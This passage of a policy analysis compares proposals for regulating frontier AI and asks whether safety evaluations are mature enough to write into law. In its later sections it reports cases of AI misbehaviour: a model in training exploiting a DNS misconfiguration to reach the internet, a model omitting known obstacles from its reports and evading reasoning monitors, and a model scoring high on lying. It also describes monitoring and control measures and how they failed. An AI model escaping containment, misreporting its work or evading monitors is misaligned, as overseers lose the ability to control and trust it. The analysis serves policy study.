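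The minimum could rise but never fall, which would prevent companies from weakening their commitments under competitive pressure. The regulator would learn from the best company practices without being limited to them. If a developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator might require it of every developer, which might make companies reluctant to reveal how much they can do.

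A rising minimum could also preserve a mistake. ARI would allow technical requirements to loosen as the science improves, as long as the margin of safety doesn't shrink. But if virology scores turned out to measure the wrong thing, the regulator would have to show that removing an early limit on them left the public just as safe. That could be difficult when nobody can measure the risk well.

Anthropic's proposed framework, published in June, would cover developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. These developers would certify each year that they had followed their own safety frameworks and publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the most capable models and state in a published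 review whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. The evaluator would do considerably more than an Illinois auditor has to, because it would judge the risk itself as well as the company's compliance.

Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it is less definite about how and offers a range of options. A government agency might impose fines, forbid further releases until the company corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could allow the agency to act only on specific grounds, not on its own opinion that a model was dangerous. These grounds include a missing report, an evaluator that was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, and a finding by the developer or evaluator of significant catastrophic risk.

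That limit would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked, which is a reasonable concern given the secrecy of the current federal review. But it would also make the choice of evaluator very important. If the company and a lenient evaluator agreed that a model was safe, the agency would have to find fault with the evaluator or its access. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop for easy evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. Giving evaluators this much influence would be hard to justify without some such system.

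OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test the models' abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but the developer would decide whether to release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing its work, the developer could release the model without penalty.

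As under ARI's plan, a public body would run some of the tests, and those would be far harder to manipulate than the company's own twenty questions. But a developer could receive an alarming result, publish it and release the model anyway. Few companies would do so lightly, since a written government warning would be powerful evidence against them if a disaster followed. That deterrent is weakest when a company is desperate to keep up with a competitor, or when the possible damage is far greater than the company could pay for.

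OpenAI's reasons are that a new institution should take on responsibilities gradually and that safety shouldn't depend on a single gatekeeper. It also wants to keep releasing models in stages and learning from their use. The first reason supports delaying a veto, but not ruling one out. OpenAI's position may be changing, since the shared standards it proposed in November would make safeguards a condition of further progress.

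The three also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal system at least matched the strongest measures in its own framework, and even then only for the functions that Congress took over. ARI would let states go beyond the federal minimum.

### The bills in Congress

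The FRONTIER Act is the House bill closest to a national version of the state laws, and whether states can go further has become a central dispute over it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

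The bill would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws includes such a power. But an emergency power is a poor substitute for reviewing test plans, because if a company's own tests are weak, the secretary may not have the evidence to recognize an emergency in time.

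As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The federal requirements would then be both the minimum and the maximum in those areas. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The technology industry replies that companies need consistent rules across all fifty states, and that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses. The point about small businesses has less force here because the bill covers only developers of the largest models.

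Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released an outline of the new version, which would preserve stricter state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. She has not yet published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The answer could be unclear if, say, a state required a particular biology test while the federal law relied on audited company plans.

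Other proposals in Congress would leave companies less discretion. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a process for testing and verifying models under NIST's leadership, which comes closer to having a public body choose the tests. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Someone would still need to design tests for these abilities and set a limit for each. Singer and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, so these limits could affect current models.

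None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills from the current Congress lapse when the next one meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

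## Whether AI tests are settled enough to be written into rules

Senator Warner's bill and the plan for federal hazard levels would both need tests that a public body could name and enforce. Karnofsky doubted in 2023 that anyone knew how to write such tests. Testers have learned a great deal since then, and much of it supports his doubt, though not all of it favours company-written plans.

A test needs four qualities before a law can sensibly name it. It must be valid, meaning that its score tracks the danger legislators want to prevent. It must be repeatable, so that two competent testers get about the same score from the same model. People must agree on a pass mark or accept someone's authority to set one. The test must also stay useful for longer than it takes to amend the rule. A roadside breath test for alcohol does well on all four. Tests of frontier AI do much worse, though some of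 their faults are easier to fix than others.

### Biology tests and the danger they stand for

An uplift study is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Researchers cannot let volunteers make a real weapon, so they have to rely on written plans, harmless substitutes and expert ratings.

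In 2025 Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 could help people acquire biological weapons, using uplift trials, virology questions and questioning by experts. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model, the company still could not rule out that the model helped enough to need stricter safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards on.

More recent exercises support different conclusions. In one, described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, five teams of biologists and language-model experts designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Only two teams included specialists in plant disease, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, which suggests that the model made up for most of the missing expertise. In another exercise, science fellows at the company used the model to try to design an agent capable of mass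 harm, and their plans had serious gaps that made them only marginally feasible. A law would therefore treat the model as a near-substitute for a specialist if it named the first exercise, but not if it named the second.

Neither exercise establishes how much the model itself contributed. Seven of the nine participants in the crop exercise thought the task would have been impossible without it, but their opinion can't replace a comparison with people who worked without the model. Expert ratings also varied, with one chemistry expert scoring the model's help 0 on a scale from 0 to 4 and two others rating it comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist.

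Automated tests are cheaper and give a definite number, but that number can be misleading. Anthropic plans to retire a SecureBio test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past suppliers' order screening, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work. The automatic scoring can reject approaches that might succeed and accept ones that would never produce a functioning virus. If a law had named this test in 2025, companies would still have to meet its standard, even though one of the test's main users now doubts the results.

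Switching off a model's safeguards for a test can also distort the result. Anthropic suspects that the version it tested without safeguards had worse scientific judgment than the version it released. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Despite these problems, there is evidence of real danger. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that models were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. Anthropic found that its later model Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The evidence is good enough to justify precautions, but it gives much weaker support for a rule that depends on the difference between 49% and 51%.

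### How far a score moves with effort

Repeatability depends heavily on how long testers let a model work. They usually set a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stop the model when the budget runs out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five tests and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

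| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the test's own scale) |

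A bigger budget raises scores a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others, and a legislator couldn't tell which from the name of the test. The gain can also depend on whether testers tell the models if each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it.

The effect is especially large in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert and estimates the longest that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimate for the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a law required safeguards at eight hours, the token budget used in the test could determine whether one of these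 models needed them.

Tools and prompts can affect test scores as much as tokens do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a coding test with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

A law could solve much of this by specifying the budget, the tools and the number of attempts. AISI does this when it compares new models with old ones, capping each task at 2.5 million tokens. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their limit. Newer models also usually make better use of a large budget, so the understatement tends to grow, and a fixed protocol can become less accurate even though it is repeatable.

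Even a routine software update to a test can change a close result. When Anthropic updated its version of SecureBio's virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55%, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and is probably right. But if the legal limit had been 57%, the update would have changed which model exceeded it.

Safeguards can also interfere with testing when outsiders use the public version of a model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that one evaluator had nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions refused, and describes a test in which another model took over partway through some tasks. A law can fix this more easily than it can fix a test's validity, by requiring developers to give official testers a version without safeguards.

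### Choosing a pass mark

Anthropic sets thresholds for its AI safety tests but doesn't treat them as decisive. It considers a virology score notable if it matches the human expert average of 22.1%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The model also exceeded the company's 80% threshold on two longer tasks about obtaining a pathogen. Yet Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and it applies the safeguards as if it could.

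The most important thresholds in cybersecurity are described in words rather than numbers. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be to count as "hardened."

A numerical limit has to be tied to a particular test, and results can differ widely between tests. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, on a separate test using real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" tier. The model would therefore reach a limit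 based on ExploitBench but not one that required success on an Elite challenge.

Some good tests can't have a common pass mark because only one company can run them. Anthropic checks whether a model could replace its researchers by giving it old snapshots of the company's code, logs and messages and asking it to diagnose problems that engineers there later solved. Anthropic thinks such a model would score at least 85%. The test is probably closer to the real work than any public test, but a legislature couldn't reasonably require other developers to test their models on faults in Anthropic's systems.

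Still, lack of agreement is a weaker objection than lack of validity. How much risk to accept is a political decision, and governments can make it without everyone's agreement, as they do with speed limits. China's officials chose a 90% threshold for chatbot answers. A government could also set a threshold for a virology test, but that wouldn't make the test any better at detecting dangerous models.

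### Five months to build, beaten at the first attempt

Cybersecurity tests now stay useful for only a very short time. AISI builds simulated company networks (cyber ranges) and instructs models to break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. The network was small and weakly defended. AISI expected such ranges to stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

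AISI then built harder tests, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports AISI as saying that Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that "it was solved the first time we used it".

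Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models had no safeguards and faced no human defenders, and that a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. A corrected range might last longer, and the result doesn't show that the models could reliably break into a well-defended company. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time in the same range, so the newer models' success reflects a large improvement in ability as well as the flaws in the test.

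Some of the tests that developers run themselves have also become too easy to measure what new models can do. Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges from 2024. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic used, in all ten trials, and in April 2026 Anthropic called the test "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models. Anthropic has also stopped running many of its automated tests of whether a model can do AI research, because recent models have beaten the best human results.

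A test that models can already pass may still be useful to a legislature. If a law requires strict security for any model that can solve Zero Energy, the requirement takes effect when a model solves it and can go on applying to stronger models for years. A rule that blocks release above a certain score is much less durable, because it would soon block nearly every new frontier model, including those with adequate safeguards. But even the security rule needs a harder test once regulators have to decide which models require still stricter measures.

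### The pace of standards and legislation

According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, every three to twelve years.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and its two newest results were above that trend. If the trend continued, task length would grow about 200-fold in three years and 7,000-fold in five. Over those five years, a two-hour limit would grow to about seven working years of a human expert's work. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, and it could easily break. But even at a small fraction of that speed, a test would go badly out of date between reviews.

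Legislatures can move faster than standards bodies, but they can't amend statutes fast enough to keep up with AI models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, nineteen months after the legislature first passed it. If the act had named The Last Ones as its cybersecurity test, a model would have beaten that test nine months before the law applied. A model would also have beaten the replacement test, which took AISI five months to build.

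Governments therefore often leave the detail to standards bodies. In an essay on standards for advanced AI, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung explain that American laws often refer to standards private organisations have already written. The EU more often passes a general law and then asks European bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to supply the technical detail. Either way, experts can usually update a standard faster than legislators can update a law. But the process depends on consensus, and industry employees are heavily represented in it. O'Keefe and colleagues thought creating a faster body for advanced AI would take several years.

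Europe's "state of the art" requirement partly avoids the delay, because it becomes stricter as tests improve. A law could also name the tester and let it choose the test, as OpenAI's proposal for mandatory evaluations by CAISI would do. CAISI wouldn't have to ask Congress to replace a beaten test, so it could do so before the next model arrived, as AISI does. The drawback is that developers would know less about what they had to pass.

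### Rules about how to test

Much of safety practice changes more slowly than the tests. Ziosi and colleagues compared five company frameworks with international risk management standards, some from fields such as medical devices. They recommend that future standards for frontier AI specify who is responsible for decisions, when outside experts must take part, how staff can report violations, and what a company can do after a bad result. Companies would also have to justify their thresholds and connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm. Holtman, who argued that a product should stay off the market if experts can't agree how to verify it, is a co-author.

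These requirements don't specify particular tests, so they don't become obsolete when a model beats a test. NIST's October practices for AI agents, such as monitored gateways and fast shutdown, are similarly durable. But existing general standards aren't enough by themselves. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they predate general-purpose AI and rarely include outside testing, while company frameworks often do.

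A law could also prescribe how thoroughly developers test. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores across a range of budgets and to state their protocol. They also offer a simple measure of whether a score has levelled off. If *y*(*B*) is the score, in percentage points, with the full budget *B*, the measure is

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Here *g* is the gain in points for each tenfold increase in the token budget, and they call growth weak if *g* is below 1. Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Then *g* is about 10, and the developer has clearly stopped too early. Growth would be weak only if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

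McFadyen and colleagues describe scores levelling off but do not propose it as a legal requirement, and such a requirement would need care. Scores may level off because the model's tools are poor, even though it could do better with good ones. On AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so this requirement would have meant testing with larger token budgets. AISI is now trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result.

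Cost is not a serious obstacle in this field. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price per token, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most about $41,000. A developer with revenue above $500 million could afford ten or a hundred times as much. Biology studies that need scarce specialists are harder to scale up, which is another reason to set different requirements for different dangers.

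### What bad tests do to company plans

Company-written plans depend on the same tests. If a virology test doesn't show whether a novice could make a weapon, it is no more informative because the developer chose it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that even a framework that explains elicitation relatively clearly could include more detail about how much computing power goes into fine-tuning.

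Companies, however, can quickly abandon a bad test and combine many kinds of evidence, as Anthropic did when its tests of AI research stopped being informative. Its main evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 can't replace its researchers is now its staff's experience of working with the model, supported by internal measurements that it partly withholds. This may well be better evidence than an obsolete test, but outsiders can't repeat it. When Anthropic relied on similar experience for Mythos Preview, it conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

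The same uncertainty can support a simple rule that doesn't depend on an exact score. Anthropic applies its biological safeguards to Mythos 5.1 without having established that the model crosses the threshold, partly because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones that had the same safeguards. A law could require every developer to follow this approach, so that once one model needs a safeguard, any more capable model would need it too unless the developer could show otherwise. Regulators would still need to compare models' general abilities, but they could use many tests at once and replace those that stopped being useful.

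## How companies have used their freedom, and whether outsiders can check

Because the tests are so unsettled, a company-written plan depends heavily on the company's judgment and its willingness to act on a bad result. Developers have been writing these plans since 2023, long enough to see how they use the freedom.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made the most detailed comparison in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement with each score, so companies can dispute individual scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

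They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can't easily blame immature science. Any company can appoint an executive to take charge of risk, but the median score for doing so was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. But in risk analysis, even the imaginary company gets only 39%. Part of that shortfall is probably due to a lack of developed methods, and a regulator writing the plan would have the same problem.

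Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already thought of. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, usually because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control over a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do. Many said they "may consider" a step as serious as a pause, and often left unclear who would make the final decision.

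These scores record whether a company has made a commitment in writing, not how good the commitment is or what the company does in practice, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. One of the researchers also led the work on the ideal framework behind the criteria, which favours the advance detail that Anthropic considers unwise. The 18% score is therefore little guide to how safe a typical company is, but it does show that outsiders have few firm promises to hold companies to. Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, because the company rewrote its policy two months later.

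### What the revisions tightened and loosened

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its safety policy. In March 2025 it added one threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state weapons programme and another for models that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that reaching either threshold would require new security protections.

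In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls ASL-3. Its 2023 policy had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time the company reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic hadn't fully done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited a revision from October 2024. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy no longer included. Anthropic had disclosed this change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in its main list of changes.

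Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as much thinner than the company's scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies. On this account, California can enforce only Anthropic's vague promises, because the detailed ones are voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves a similar purpose, covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around human oversight.

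In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards fell short. It added risk reports every three to six months, a roadmap of planned safety work, and points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can block a major advance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any of it at any time. By August, the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and its rules for redacting and reviewing risk reports, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

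Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, called this pressure "enormous" but didn't think it had led the company to unreasonable judgments. His point supports having outsiders run the tests more than it supports having them write the test plans.

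Amodei has defended both the rewrite and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, in a reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He listed precautions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Its biological filters block so much legitimate work that competitors use them as a selling point against it. These precautions show that a company with discretion will sometimes do more than a minimum standard requires, but Anthropic could drop them at any time without breaking a promise.

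Some of the other two companies' commitments also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, and allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the adjustment. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version added an approach to models that deceive their developers, but said that Google's adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

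Each company can justify such a clause, since holding back alone may achieve little if a rival releases the same dangerous ability. But if every company has one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. SaferAI's researchers warn of a similar problem when companies measure their risk against their competitors'.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is probably the best evidence in favour of company discretion. In July, OpenAI's models were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, there were early signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.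 Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the breach, it had focused on the runs it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, automated detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems for investigation. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

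The monitoring systems should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work. One weakness, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), is that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

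The stronger isolation failed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the halt, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

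OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's revised rules in November. Frontier training no longer has live access to the internet, and a central control can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But if the August procedure still applies, an hour could pass between the detection of a problem and that order.

No American state law specifies safeguards this strict, and a legislature would have struggled to write them within four months of the breach. OpenAI also accepted delays that its competitors didn't have to. But it adopted these rules only after two containment failures, and it can still relax them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said whether it lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety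 monitoring*).

### When a promise conflicted with a release

Companies have also released models in ways that appeared to contradict their own frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Its framework called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers hadn't intended. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Gallagher notes that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both found the wording clear.

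The Midas Project alleged that this release broke SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Fortune reported that month that the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI safety but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That is normal for a prosecutor, but it left other developers without guidance on whether an unclear sentence in their own framework would protect them.

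Google's case concerned whether an improved product needed new tests. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

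Before this, companies had sometimes published safety reports late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Each company justified its decision with a label it had chosen itself, "experimental" or "not frontier".

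xAI broke the clearest promise of all. Its framework, which it completed in August 2025, six months after its deadline under the Seoul commitments, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The exact number let outsiders spot the problem immediately, which they could never have done with a promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low". It didn't stop the release.

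Some failures look like plain mistakes. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters weren't running on its contractors' conversations, about 133 million in total, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. OpenAI also disclosed in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as Zvi records.

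David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wrote when he resigned in 2026 that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that people needed to talk about culture as well as specific rules or new laws. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and agrees that determined people can game any rule. If so, prescriptive standards would have the same problem, since a developer that games its own test plan would presumably try to game the government's.

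### Bad authors and missing checks

Several of these failures would also have happened if a public body had written the same words. A government rule requiring biological filters would not have switched them on for Anthropic's contractors. A government limit of 50% on MASK would not have stopped xAI if nobody enforced it, and Google could still have disputed whether Deep Think was a new model under a regulator's definition. These cases are evidence that companies need somebody to check on them, but only weak evidence that companies shouldn't write the plans.

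Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is different, because a company can't repeal a regulator's rule. Anthropic also couldn't have met a detailed public requirement with a thinner document. The poor governance scores count against company authorship too, since most companies left out arrangements that at least one competitor had shown to be workable. An auditor who only checked compliance would have found nothing wrong in these cases. Gallagher similarly argues that an auditor would probably pass Anthropic's compliance framework because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. A public minimum that companies couldn't weaken would have dealt with all three problems while letting each company write the rest of its plan.

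The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute involves both problems. Any author can write an unclear sentence, but OpenAI could also decide what its own sentence meant when one reading would have delayed a product. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A law could treat safety frameworks the same way, which would give companies a reason to write clearly.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

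In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its February report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

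The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This verdict is much less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe because it is weak, each more capable model needs a new argument, and METR thought Anthropic's other arguments were not strong enough to replace this one.

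The review also provides direct evidence on what the public can learn from a company's published documents. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful expert who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

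METR's access has varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. This suggests that a reviewer without formal power can still get a company to rewrite a weak argument.

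In a later and much more extensive investigation, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that progress had become roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Their estimate was highly uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

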